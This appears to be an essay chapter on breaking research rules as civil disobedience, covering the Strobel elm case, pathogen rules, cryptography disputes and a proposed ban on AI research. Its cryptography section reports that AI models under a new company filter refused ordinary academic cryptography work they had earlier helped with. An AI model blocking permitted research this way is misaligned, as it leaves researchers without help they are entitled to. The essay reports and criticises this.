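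The instructions could solve many of the problems in the tuberculosis example. NIH could state that the "non-trivial likelihood" threshold applies to both categories, name a baseline strain for comparisons, and give examples of resistance studies that need no review. It could also promise not to punish honest mistakes that researchers report promptly. None of this would require changing the policy, though the White House must approve each agency's plans.

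NIH is also rewriting its safety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines on recombinant DNA, which date from 1976, with a policy that covers all biological hazards and reduces the paperwork for low-risk research. Researchers and the public had until 19 October to respond. The draft deals with how laboratories should handle hazardous material safely, whereas the July policy determines which experiments the government will refuse to fund.

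### The Netherlands and the World Health Organization

In the bird flu case, the Dutch permit depended on containment, not on whether the experiment was worth doing. The American policy does take into account the danger of the result, but it restricts only federal funding. A privately funded group that wanted to repeat the ferret experiments might therefore face no gain-of-function policy in the United States, while in the Netherlands it would have to satisfy officials about containment. Dutch officials also used export controls to require a licence for publication. The new American policy does not change US export controls.

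In 2022, the World Health Organization published a framework for governing risky life-science research, which offers guidance to governments and scientific institutions but has no legal force. That December, Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022) called for stronger American rules in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*. They described the framework as a reminder that many countries still lacked both awareness of the problem and the structures to deal with it. In such a country, a laboratory may face no outside review of a dangerous experiment unless a foreign funder requires one.

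## Can breaking a research rule be justified as civil disobedience?

A rule strict enough to stop dangerous experiments will sometimes stop harmless ones too, as critics say the American suspensions did in tuberculosis research. A scientist who is sure that a rule has wrongly stopped her work can wait or appeal, but she may feel entitled to break it. Gary Strobel, a plant pathologist at Montana State University, broke one in 1987 and called it civil disobedience. On the standard account, civil disobedience is an open, conscientious and non-violent breach of law meant to change a law or policy. Strobel's experiment probably endangered nobody, but it was a poor example of civil disobedience.

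### Fourteen elm trees

Dutch elm disease, a fungal infection, had killed millions of American elms. A common bacterium makes an antibiotic against the fungus, but too little to be useful. Strobel repeatedly mated this bacterium with another that inserted some of its own DNA at random. He screened 15,000 of the resulting bacteria and found one that made far more of the antibiotic, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gene Test on Alfalfa Plots Faces U.S. Probe*. He wanted to try it outdoors.

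In June 1987 he asked an official at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) what review he needed, and learned that he had to get the agency's approval first. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987), a report to Congress, gives the dates. He applied on 15 June and injected the bacteria into 14 elms on the Bozeman campus three days later. He did not ask the university's biosafety committee to review the experiment until 13 July. He admitted to the injections on 12 August, as Time's *Montana State's Troublesome Elms* reported.

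Strobel said that waiting for the EPA would have delayed him by a year. He considered the regulations too restrictive and said that the bacteria had already passed a test in Holland, according to Associated Press' *EPA Chastizes Professor for Bacteria Test*. "I'm expressing civil disobedience," he said. After meeting the committee, he said that he had chosen to do something about Dutch elm disease rather than talk about it.

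By early September he was giving a different account. He told the Los Angeles Times that he had not known about the regulation when he started. Once he learned of it, he said, he carried on because applying would have delayed him by a year and because he did not think the bacterium was genetically engineered. "I'm a law-abiding scientist," he added. His claim of ignorance is hard to reconcile with the EPA official's answer in June, and the biosafety committee did not accept it. According to the GAO, he later admitted that he had been wrong to go ahead and said he had spoken in anger when he talked of defying the rules.

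He had a better case when he argued that some of the rules did not apply. In *Strobel: 'I Have Acted in Good Faith'*, a statement in *The Scientist*, he wrote that the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA did not cover his bacteria. He also said the Department of Agriculture had told him it had no regulation on releasing harmless bacteria of this kind at a small site. The biosafety committee agreed with him about the NIH guidelines, because it did not believe the strain contained recombinant DNA. In January 1988 The New York Times reported that one agency had cleared him of breaking genetics rules. But the committee found that the EPA's rules did apply, and the EPA had told him to wait.

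Few of the people involved thought the bacteria were dangerous. In Time's *The Renegade Researcher*, an EPA spokesman said that nature had enough controls to keep them from getting out of hand. The main exception was Jeremy Rifkin, an activist who campaigned against releasing engineered organisms. He feared that such bacteria might multiply out of control and demanded that the government destroy the trees.

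Many people who weren't worried about the bacteria were angry about the breach. The Industrial Biotechnology Association said it was "appalled at the blatant arrogance" of Strobel and urged the EPA to "throw the book" at him. Its member companies needed the public to believe that biotechnologists obeyed the rules. Robert Cowen quoted the association's statement in *Playing fast and loose with genetic engineering research rules*, in The Christian Science Monitor. He thought Strobel had put his university at risk as well as himself. "That isn't 'civil disobedience,'" he wrote. "It's just plain selfishness." Bernard Davis, a bacterial physiologist at Harvard, told The New York Times that many researchers would "secretly cheer", but that "the law is the law".

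According to Brock, in *Campus Reacts to Strobel*, Strobel's colleagues criticised him harshly, while university leaders welcomed the attention to how federal regulation affected science. The president, William Tietz, said he was not upset about the notoriety, but he reprimanded Strobel in September.

Strobel had broken the rule to save a year. The EPA sent him a warning letter and told him that for a year he would need a co-sponsor for any experiment he submitted. An official admitted that these sanctions were mild, but the agency had no power to do more to a first offender. A second offence could have brought a $1,000 fine and possibly a prosecution. In early September, about eleven weeks after the experiment began, Strobel ended it by cutting down the elms himself with a chainsaw, in tears, and the trunks were incinerated.

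### What counts as civil disobedience

The philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He defined it as a public, non-violent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. People who commit it appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and they accept the penalty to show that they respect the legal system while objecting to part of it.

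An act can meet this definition and still be wrong. Rawls thought civil disobedience in a nearly just society was justified only against a clear and serious injustice, such as denying some citizens equal basic liberties, and only after ordinary political appeals had failed. He added that groups with equally good grievances might have to coordinate, because too much disobedience at once could damage a just constitution.

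The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defined civil disobedience more loosely in *The Authority of Law* (1979), as a politically motivated breach of law meant either to help change a law or policy or to protest against it. His definition doesn't require the act to be public or non-violent, and it leaves open whether the act is right. Raz denied that citizens of a liberal state have a general right to civil disobedience, since they have lawful ways to take part in politics, but he thought particular acts could still be justified.

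In *Expert Report* (2023), written for a Canadian trial of two climate activists, the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee also drops some of Rawls's conditions. She describes civil disobedience as a conscientious breach of a legal norm that communicates an objection and seeks change through persuasion rather than coercion. She does not think protesters must warn the authorities in advance, because the authorities would often stop them. But if an action will interfere with emergency services, she considers it a mark of civility to warn those services and to take responsibility afterwards. She thinks climate activism that breaks the law is justified only if it has a just cause, is a last resort and is parsimonious, which roughly means that it does no more than the cause requires.

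Brownlee treats non-violence as a condition for defending civil disobedience, not as part of its definition. Following Raz, she points out that a peaceful strike by ambulance workers can do more harm than a minor act of property damage. Laboratory work is an even clearer case, because a virologist can start an epidemic without any violence. The harm an experiment might do therefore matters more than whether it is violent.

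Disobedience can be direct or indirect. In direct disobedience, people break the rule they object to. Gandhi and his followers collected salt from the shore in 1930 to defy a British salt law. In the 1970s and 1980s the Canadian doctor Henry Morgentaler provided abortions that the Criminal Code forbade, and said openly that this was civil disobedience. The Supreme Court upheld his acquittal in 1988, which decriminalised abortion in Canada. In indirect disobedience, people break a law they do not object to, such as one against trespass, to draw attention to another. Rawls wanted to allow for both, writing that if a government passed a harsh and vague law against treason, "it would not be appropriate to commit treason" in protest.

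Running an unauthorised experiment to protest a research rule is direct disobedience, because it breaks the rule being protested. Gandhi did the same when he collected salt, as did Morgentaler when he performed illegal abortions at his clinic. But collecting salt was harmless, and Morgentaler's patients had chosen to come to him, whereas a risky experiment could harm people who never agreed to it.

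### How Strobel measures up

Strobel's breach was peaceful and probably harmless, but it was not very public. He carried out the experiment without telling the EPA, which was still considering his application, and admitted it eight weeks later. Brownlee's account would allow some delay in telling the agency, since it would have stopped him if he had announced his plans. He also brought the project to the biosafety committee himself, which counts in his favour. But he asked the committee for a review, as if the experiment still needed permission, whereas a protester would have told it that he was defying the rule and why.

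His motives are also doubtful. He had a grievance about policy that many other biologists shared, but GAO reports that he acted because he did not want the review to interfere with his field-testing schedule. Someone could break a rule for that reason while thinking it sensible for others. He then retracted his talk of defiance. A researcher could consistently say that a rule does not cover her work and would be a bad rule if it did, but she could not then claim to be law-abiding on the grounds that she had not known about it.

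He clearly fails the last-resort condition because he waited only three days for a decision. Lawful criticism of the regulations was also making progress. The Christian Science Monitor noted that, in a study published that August, the National Academy of Sciences called for a "wise balance" between experimental freedom and regulation and saw little environmental risk in many of the planned experiments.

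A year's delay to a test on elms is not the kind of injustice Rawls had in mind either. Freedom of thought is one of his basic liberties, but the EPA was regulating the release of a microbe, and Strobel could still study the bacterium indoors and say whatever he liked about it.

Strobel accepted his penalty and said he destroyed the trees voluntarily. Accepting a penalty normally shows that a protester is sincere because the penalty is a hardship. Accepting a warning letter shows much less, although Strobel seems to have faced harsher consequences informally. He later told Distinctly Montana, in its *Montana People* interview, that his grant money dried up and that he used his own savings for research.

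On Rawls's account, Strobel's act was neither justified nor really civil disobedience. Raz's definition might cover it if Strobel meant what he said in August, but Raz would still have asked why the lawful options were not good enough.

### Evasion, refusal, whistleblowing and protest

Civil disobedience differs from evasion mainly in that it has to be public, because someone who breaks a rule to change it gains nothing if nobody finds out. He Jiankui and Martin Cline, by contrast, hid their experiments because they wanted the results without interference. Strobel was somewhere in between, since he kept the experiment quiet while he set it up and defended it as a protest once people knew.

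Conscientious refusal means declining to take part in something one considers wrong, whether or not the aim is to change anyone's mind. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, for example, left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 when he learned that Germany was not going to build a bomb. A scientist who refuses to join a pathogen experiment may annoy an employer or break a contract, but she does not expose outsiders to a new hazard. She therefore needs far less justification than someone who does a forbidden experiment.

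A whistleblower reveals that someone else has broken a rule or concealed a danger. For example, a technician who tells a regulator that her laboratory covered up an infection wants the rules enforced. If she has to break a confidentiality agreement to report it, her breach informs the public about a risk instead of increasing it.

Climate protests by scientists are usually indirect disobedience. In *Civil disobedience by scientists helps press for urgent climate action* (2022), Capstick, Thierry and colleagues defend tactics such as obstructing investment banks and pasting scientific papers to government buildings. They require the action to be a last resort, avoid harm, have some chance of working, and respond to an unjust threat to people's rights to life and well-being. They also say scientists should accept the risk of arrest. All six authors have taken part in and supported such protests,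 so they are not neutral, but they cite research which found that civil disobedience made campaigns against fossil fuel projects more likely to succeed.

They argue that scientists are especially persuasive protesters because the public trusts them and can see that they are making sacrifices for their beliefs. A virologist who opposed a ban on her research could protest in the same way, for example by sitting in a ministry lobby. Unlike doing the banned experiment, this would not require everyone else to trust her judgement about safety.

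### Breaking the rules of authorship

Bart Penders and David Shaw (2020) use the rules on authorship to explore what civil disobedience could mean in science. In 1975 a journal asked a physicist to change "we" to "I" because he was the only author, and he added his cat as a co-author instead. A later genetics paper listed more than 900 undergraduates as authors because they had helped with the analysis, although many did not meet the formal criteria. Penders and Shaw think such breaches can expose unfairness in how science distributes credit. They admit that many of their examples were jokes or conveniences, and that it is often impossible to learn the motive.

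Penders and Shaw start from seven requirements that the sociologist Kees Schuyt set for civil disobedience in public life. The act must be public and non-violent, come from moral conviction, and have a symbolic connection to the rule it breaks. The person must have thought it through and tried other means first, and must accept the consequences. Penders and Shaw add an eighth requirement, that all the human co-authors agree, because a journal may retract the paper and an investigation could damage everyone's career.

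They also see a problem with openness, because an author who tells the editor that the second author is a cat will probably not get the paper published. They therefore think it reasonable to disclose the breach after publication if disclosing it earlier would keep the paper out of print.

The consent requirement also applies to experiments, where it is much harder to meet. A fake co-author can harm the other authors, who can all sign a consent form. An altered microbe could harm students, neighbours or people in another country, and the researcher cannot ask them all. She can get consent if the danger is confined to a few people, but not if the microbe is a pathogen that spreads between people.

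Delayed disclosure is harder to justify for a risky experiment than for a paper that lists a cat as an author. Readers lose little if they learn about the cat two months late, and the journal can issue a correction. If a laboratory has released an organism, the people nearby need to know at once so that they can look for symptoms, protect their crops or ask a court to stop the work. Brownlee's point about warning the emergency services fits experiments better. Even if a researcher may have an excuse for not warning the officials who would stop her, she has no excuse for hiding the danger from the people who would have to deal with it.

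### When the breach creates the danger

The main objection to civil disobedience by experiment is that the breach may create the risk the rule is meant to prevent. If a regulation forbids making a flu virus more transmissible and a virologist makes such a virus in protest, she exposes everyone who disagrees with her to the risk that it escapes. They did not consent to that risk and could not undo an escape, and her willingness to go to prison does not protect them.

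A sit-in can do harm, for instance by holding up an ambulance, but most of the harm is usually inconvenience that ends when the police carry the protesters away. It also leaves the decision with the public, because the protesters are asking for a change in policy and the government can still say no. A scientist who does a forbidden experiment, by contrast, has already done what she wanted permission to do. She may also get a publication or a patent out of it, which makes it harder for others to see her act as a protest.

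David Young, the chairman of Montana State's biosafety committee, was disappointed by Strobel's mild punishment. He told GAO that if researchers can avoid the rules whenever the risk is low, each of them will decide which experiments need a review. A similar objection could be made to any civil disobedience, since every protester decides for herself which law to break, but it seems stronger here because the purpose of a biosafety review is to have someone other than the researcher judge the risk. The review also depends on researchers submitting their experiments. In GAO's 1987 survey of committee chairs, 35% of those at public institutions thought it at least somewhat likely that research which needed their review was going on without their knowledge.

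The objection applies to some publications too. A scientist who posts instructions for making a dangerous virus gives them to people who mean harm as well as to colleagues, and she cannot take them back. Publishing a paper that the government suppressed only because it was embarrassing imposes no such risk.

Breaking a research rule may be justified when the rule itself is mistaken or corrupt. Suppose a government forbids anyone to test the drinking water near a factory owned by a minister's brother. A chemist collects samples openly, publishes the results under her own name and waits for the police. She has broken the rule directly, but the only person she has put at risk is the minister. This would be a good case of justified civil disobedience, and the argument for independent science is strongest in cases like this.

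Disobedience is harder to justify when the regulator has made an honest mistake. The researcher and the regulator disagree about whether the experiment is safe, so she can't justify ignoring the regulator by saying that it is. She would need evidence of safety that people with no stake in the work accept. Strobel had some, since the biosafety committee and an EPA spokesman both thought the danger was small, but they said so after he had made the injections.

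Another reply is that patients can die while a committee deliberates. They did not consent to the delay either, and their deaths are also irreversible. This is a serious argument for faster reviews, and in an emergency it could justify breaking a procedural rule. It is much weaker when the experiment endangers many other people, or when it is still several uncertain steps from a treatment.

A defender might also argue that sometimes only the researcher is at risk. Society lets people climb mountains, so it would be strange to forbid a scientist from taking a smaller risk for a better reason. This reply is convincing if the risk is in fact smaller and no one else shares it.

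### A heart, a potato field and a virus

A case from 1929 comes close to supporting the idea that breaking a research rule can be justified as civil disobedience. Werner Forssmann, a young surgical trainee in Eberswalde, near Berlin, threaded a thin tube through a vein in his arm into his own heart. He hoped doctors could use the method to deliver drugs quickly in an emergency. His chief had forbidden the experiment, since most doctors assumed that touching the heart this way could be fatal. Forssmann took an X-ray to prove he had done it and published the result that year. Other doctors later developed the technique, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 1956.

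Forssmann disobeyed a superior rather than a law. He wanted to prove a medical point and was not trying to change the hospital's policy, so this was not civil disobedience in Rawls's sense. But the objection about imposing risk on others hardly applies to him, because he was the one who might have died. The worst part is how he treated a nurse whose help he needed to get the instruments. She volunteered to be the subject, and by his own later account he let her think she would be, strapped her to the operating table and then used the tube on himself. This spared her the physical risk, but she could have been blamed if he had died. If he had been honest with her, his breach would have been defensible. The same argument would not justify a virologist infecting herself with a new strain of flu, because she could pass it on.

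A harmless field trial stuck in review is closer to Strobel's situation. Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had such a trial. In 1982 he and a colleague proposed to test whether bacteria with one gene removed would protect potato plants from frost. The EPA and the NIH's advisory committee both approved. *Pending and Potential Planned Introductions of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, a 1988 survey of field tests, reports that lawsuits by Rifkin's foundation and local opposition then prevented a test in autumn 1986. Lindow planted his potatoes on 29 April 1987, after what Webster, in *Release Also Frees Scientist*, called a five-year journey. Seven weeks later, Strobel injected his elms with a bacterium of the same species.

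If Lindow had planted in 1986 without permission, he would have had a much better case than Strobel. He had tried the lawful route for four years, and two expert bodies had judged the trial acceptable. Planting would still have been hard to justify. His opponents were using the courts, as they were entitled to, and planting before the case was decided would have deprived them of a hearing. Frost damage to potatoes costs farmers money, but a few more months of it was not a grave injustice, and the lawful route did eventually work.

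Disobedience is easier to justify when researchers have no workable legal route to approval. An agency might leave an application for a safe trial unanswered for years, with no deadline and no right of appeal, while people go hungry because frost destroys their crops. Independent biologists might think that the organism will die out after the season, and the farmers next door might agree to the trial. On my reading, a researcher who then announced the date and planted in front of reporters would meet Brownlee's conditions at least as well as many climate protesters do. Rawls might still object that bad administration does not violate a basic liberty.

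The experiment with a small chance of a pandemic is the hardest to defend, even if delay costs lives. Suppose a treatment would save 20,000 people a year, and an experiment has a 5% chance of leading to it. A review would take one year and would then move the work to a laboratory where the danger is negligible. By going ahead now, the researcher expects to save:

0.05 × 20,000 × 1 year = 1,000 lives

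If her own laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an escape that kills 10 million people, the expected loss is also 1,000 lives, so the expected harm seems to equal the expected benefit. But if the risk is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower than she thinks, the expected loss is either 10,000 lives or 100, and the average is 5,050. The errors do not cancel out, because an underestimate adds far more expected deaths than an overestimate removes. Risk estimates for the bird flu experiments differed by much more than a factor of ten.

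The unilateralist's curse makes defiance harder to justify, because the researcher who defies the ban is likely to be the one who most underestimates the danger. Even if she estimated the danger correctly, the people she put at risk would have had no say. Defiance might be justified if a pandemic were already raging, the government were corrupt and the forbidden experiment would almost certainly end the pandemic, but a researcher who believes she is in that situation is much more likely to be mistaken than right.

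### Does a good outcome justify the breach?

Strobel's bacterium turned out to be useful. Montana State University credits his laboratory with discovering the pseudomycins, a group of antifungal antibiotics, and says they came from the bacterium in the elm controversy. Distinctly Montana reports that the pseudomycins worked against human yeast infections and that the drug company Eli Lilly licensed them in the early 1990s.

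This does little to justify the injections. Crediting the breach with the drug research would require showing that the research would have happened later, or not at all, if he had waited for the EPA. His laboratory could study the antibiotic without putting the bacteria into trees outdoors, and the elms were burned within three months.

A good outcome is also poor evidence that an experiment was safe, because an experiment with a small chance of disaster will usually end without one. If two researchers take the same risk and only one starts an outbreak, the other was luckier but did not make a better decision. Forssmann's Nobel Prize does not show that he was right to try the experiment. His best defence is that he had good reason to think it would work and was risking his own life, both of which would have been true even if he had died.

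An experiment's success may reasonably give a regulator grounds to relax the rule, or a court grounds for a lighter sentence. But if universities and journals treat success as a full excuse, they encourage other researchers to take similar risks, perhaps with more dangerous experiments.

### When disobedience would be defensible

A researcher can try many lawful options before breaking a rule. She can ask the regulator for a written ruling on whether the rule covers her work. This would have been sensible for Strobel, since he was right about the NIH guidelines. She can also ask for a faster review, propose a safer version of the experiment or continue working indoors while she waits. If the regulator refuses, she can appeal, publish her objections and lobby legislators with colleagues who agree. Erasmus fought the export licence requirement in court without breaking it.

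If none of this works, an unauthorised experiment could be defensible under these conditions:

1. The rule does serious harm, for example by hiding evidence of a danger or keeping an urgently needed treatment from patients. Losing a field season or a race with a rival is not enough.
2. Lawful options have failed, or would clearly come too late to prevent that harm.
3. The experiment poses no significant risk to anyone who has not agreed to it, and specialists with no stake in the work confirm this beforehand.
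4. The researcher can stop the experiment and reverse its effects if she turns out to be wrong.
5. She tells anyone it could affect before she starts, and tells the authorities no later than the day she does it.
6. She does no more than she needs to in order to make her point or prevent the harm.
7. She accepts the penalty and gives up any patent or prize money from the work.

Telling people in advance may mean that the police arrive before the experiment begins. The protest can still succeed, because a scientist may win more support by being led out of a potato field in front of cameras than by growing the potatoes. The last condition is stricter than anything in Rawls or Brownlee, but it would help the public tell a protester from someone who only wanted to be the first to do the experiment.

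The chemist who tests the water meets all seven conditions. Forssmann could have met most of them if he had been honest with the nurse, and Strobel met few. Making a virus capable of starting a pandemic could never meet the third condition, however bad the rule against it was. A virologist who opposes such a rule would have to protest by breaking a different law, as climate scientists do.

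## How does the dispute arise in AI and cryptography research?

Cryptography, the science of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them, protects bank transfers, software updates and private conversations. A method for breaking a widely used code could let criminals or spies read and forge messages until everyone has switched to another. To find such a method, a researcher may need only mathematics and, increasingly, an AI model, whereas making a forbidden virus requires a laboratory. Because the danger lies in the knowledge itself, restrictions on cryptography come much closer to restrictions on thought and speech than a laboratory containment rule does.

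### Cryptographers and the NSA

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own. It had little competition from universities until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

The next year the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) planned a symposium that included papers on cryptography. Joseph Meyer warned in a letter that the speakers and the institute might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. According to Stanford Magazine's *keeping secrets*, academics were alarmed because, if Meyer had read the law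 correctly, publishing a paper on cryptography was legally equivalent to exporting a nuclear weapon. On a university lawyer's advice, Hellman presented his students' papers himself so that the students would not bear the legal risk. The government ultimately did not prosecute anyone.

The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes Meyer's warning as unofficial, but the government also acted officially. In 1978 it put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, which made it a crime for him to discuss his invention. It lifted the order within about two months, after protests. In 1980 the National Science Foundation declined to fund part of a proposal by the cryptographer Leonard Adleman because the NSA wanted to fund that part itself, and Adleman worried that the agency's funding would come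 with secrecy requirements.

In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended a compromise in which researchers would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication but could ignore its advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Hellman later recalled telling the agency's director that a compulsory system would backfire, because angry researchers would give a hundred talks about a paper before submitting it. The agency could not stop researchers from talking, so it needed their voluntary cooperation, and the same applies to any rule that restricts sharing knowledge.

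The dispute reached the courts in the 1990s with *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, called Snuffle, and a paper explaining it. The State Department told him that he needed an arms exporter's licence. After he sued in 1995, the department dropped this requirement for the paper but kept it for the code. A district judge ruled that source code was speech, and in 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed with her that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants lacked basic protections, such as court review of a refusal. They left open the possibility that the government could restrict a dangerous program.

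The full appeal court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. The case ended in 2003 without a final ruling, after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. Another appeal court had meanwhile held in a different case that source code is protected speech. American cryptographers therefore have good legal arguments against being required to get a licence to publish, but no Supreme Court decision to rely on.

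Bernstein obeyed the rule while he fought it, as Erasmus later did in the Netherlands. Other people broke it openly. In 1995 the British computer scientist Adam Back condensed a well-known encryption method into a few lines of code, and American protesters printed them on T-shirts, which were arguably illegal to show to a foreigner. This was direct civil disobedience, and it endangered nobody because the method had been public for years. Publishing a new way to break a code that banks still use could do real harm.

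### The NSA's reported request in 2026

By 2026 AI models had become good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in encryption. At least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption (VandeHei 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). They had not broken encryption in general, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 2 December the NSA publicly called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

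Press reports over the next few days said the NSA had also asked the companies to pause their cryptography research and to confine further work to small teams cooperating with the agency. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, cited two anonymous sources who said all three companies had complied. They said Google's research had stopped in November, and one of them said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. VandeHei was unsure whether all the companies had stopped.

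Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement on 5 December that did not mention a pause. The companies said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They said they had restricted access to the findings, were withholding their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They also defended testing their models' code-breaking abilities, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

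The NSA said on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was helping the companies defend themselves against foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause. This makes it hard to tell whether anyone obeyed a rule. The request has no known penalty, and its terms are not public. Unlike Bernstein, who could challenge a written refusal in court, a cryptographer who objects to a private understanding between an agency and a company has no document to challenge.

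The day before the joint statement, Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner and a founder of modern cryptography, had argued that caution about disclosure should not slow research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes coordination with security agencies and thinks researchers should disclose a weakness carefully when defenders need time to respond. But she argues that people trust a code because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. If legitimate researchers stop trying, any weakness remains, and an adversary may find it first. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on her reputation. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, similarly warns that limits on finding weaknesses could leave American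 consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

Intelligence officials had a different fear, that China could steal the companies' work. A pause makes more sense if theft is likelier than independent discovery. Suppose five groups in hostile countries each have a 10% chance of finding a certain weakness in the next year. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41, or 41%

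If American companies also do the research, and there is a 5% chance that spies steal the result, the total danger rises only to 44%, and defenders get a warning. But if each hostile group has only a 0.5% chance, the research raises the danger from about 2.5% to 7.4%. The companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too, though few rivals have comparable models and computing power. Even a short pause could help if governments and companies used it to replace the weak codes. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027.

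The NSA was also considering lasting restrictions, according to The Jerusalem Post's sources. These included security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a requirement that the agency see any significant finding first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. But the NSA has a conflict of interest, because it exploits weaknesses in codes that foreigners use. If it saw findings first, it could exploit a flaw before anyone fixed it. In this case it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected, but a law should not depend on its always doing so.

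Anthropic then announced its own restrictions. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) quotes its policy, which forbids customers to use its models to develop new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography. The company expected this to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on one line of models, and acknowledged that its safeguards might also block permitted work, including some number theory. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, is not reassured. He says that models were already refusing to help colleagues with ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier. The percentage is also less reassuring than it looks, because so few customers are cryptographers that a filter could block most of their research and still affect hardly any sessions.

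Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate, but fears that the NSA could end independent cryptography "without firing a shot". Large companies might negotiate exceptions that universities and small firms would not get. The First Amendment would not obviously help those left out, since it limits the government, and a company may generally decide what its product does. They would have a better case if they could show that the government had pressured the company into imposing the restrictions.

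### A proposal to prohibit AI research

Some people want to restrict research on AI itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, believes that building artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) with present methods would probably cause human extinction. In 2025 its researchers drafted an international agreement to prevent this, which would control the specialised chips used to train AI and prohibit some kinds of research.

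They think limits on chips would not be enough because AI also improves through better data and better algorithms. An algorithm here is the procedure by which a model learns, and a better one gets the same ability from less computing. A 2024 study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 64,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 chips four years later, after six halvings. A treaty that capped the number of chips would have to keep lowering the cap and eventually control equipment that ordinary businesses own.

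Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Why a research ban?*, part of that supplement, points to a single 2017 paper that described the kind of algorithm behind today's language models. Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know how many more breakthroughs it would take before AI could build still smarter AI, and that it might be one or five.

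The eight-month estimate comes from a period when researchers had more computing power every year, and some of their discoveries depended on the increase. A strict limit on chips would probably slow progress in algorithms too. The case for a separate research ban therefore depends on how much researchers can discover with little computing power.

### Forecasts of compliance

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms. But they judge that making it illegal to publish clever new ones would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations", and that the police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, makes a less optimistic guess in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). He expects total effort on the most advanced AI research to fall to about 1–10% of its former level, though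 he calls this figure informal and speculative.

Both forecasts are judgements by people who favour a ban, and no survey or experiment supports either number. They also measure different things. If 30,000 people do the relevant research, which fits Scher's estimate of tens of thousands, Yudkowsky and Soares's 0.1% would be 30 people, while Scher's 1–10% of former effort would equal the work of 300 to 3,000. Yudkowsky and Soares may be counting people who would never have published an algorithm anyway, whereas Scher counts only the effort that continues.

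Even Scher's range would make a large difference if progress were proportional to effort. At a tenth of the effort, the computing needed for training would halve every 80 months instead of every eight, so four years of research would make training about 1.5 times as efficient instead of 64 times. In the earlier example of laboratories defying a ban on a pandemic virus, one breach was enough for disaster. A few rule-breakers matter less here because algorithms usually improve gradually, unless one rule-breaker makes the breakthrough that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

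A study by Scher's colleague Peter Barnett (2025) makes the forecasts less reassuring. Barnett found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed less computing power than eight H100s (high-end AI chips) provide. Scher says eight H100s are more than an average consumer owns, but too few for any detection method he knows of to find reliably. A ban would therefore have to rely heavily on voluntary compliance. However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and the large tests that reveal this are easier to notice.

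Biologists mostly seem to have obeyed their moratoria, but those were narrower than a ban on AI research would be, and the 1974 pause lasted only months. An AI ban would also end many careers and wipe out enormous investments. On the other hand, it would carry criminal penalties, which the 1974 pause did not, and Scher expects investors to leave once the work is illegal. He also thinks AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves. If so, a forecast based on how many human researchers would quit could be badly wrong.

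### How governments might check

Scher groups 28 measures by what they target. Governments could look for secret projects through whistleblowers, intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers, and international search warrants. They could put auditors in the companies most able to do forbidden research, review the companies' code automatically, and require them to register their plans and submit results before publication. Inspectors could also monitor how large collections of chips are used. A last set of measures would keep algorithms, data and models capable of AI research from spreading.

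Several of these measures have precedents. US nuclear regulators have stationed resident inspectors at power plants since 1978, and America's financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, though none has ever done so. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would be most useful against secret projects. He is unsure how easy it would be to verify a research ban, and some of his measures, especially those for monitoring chips, still need technical work.

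### Objections to a ban, and the replies

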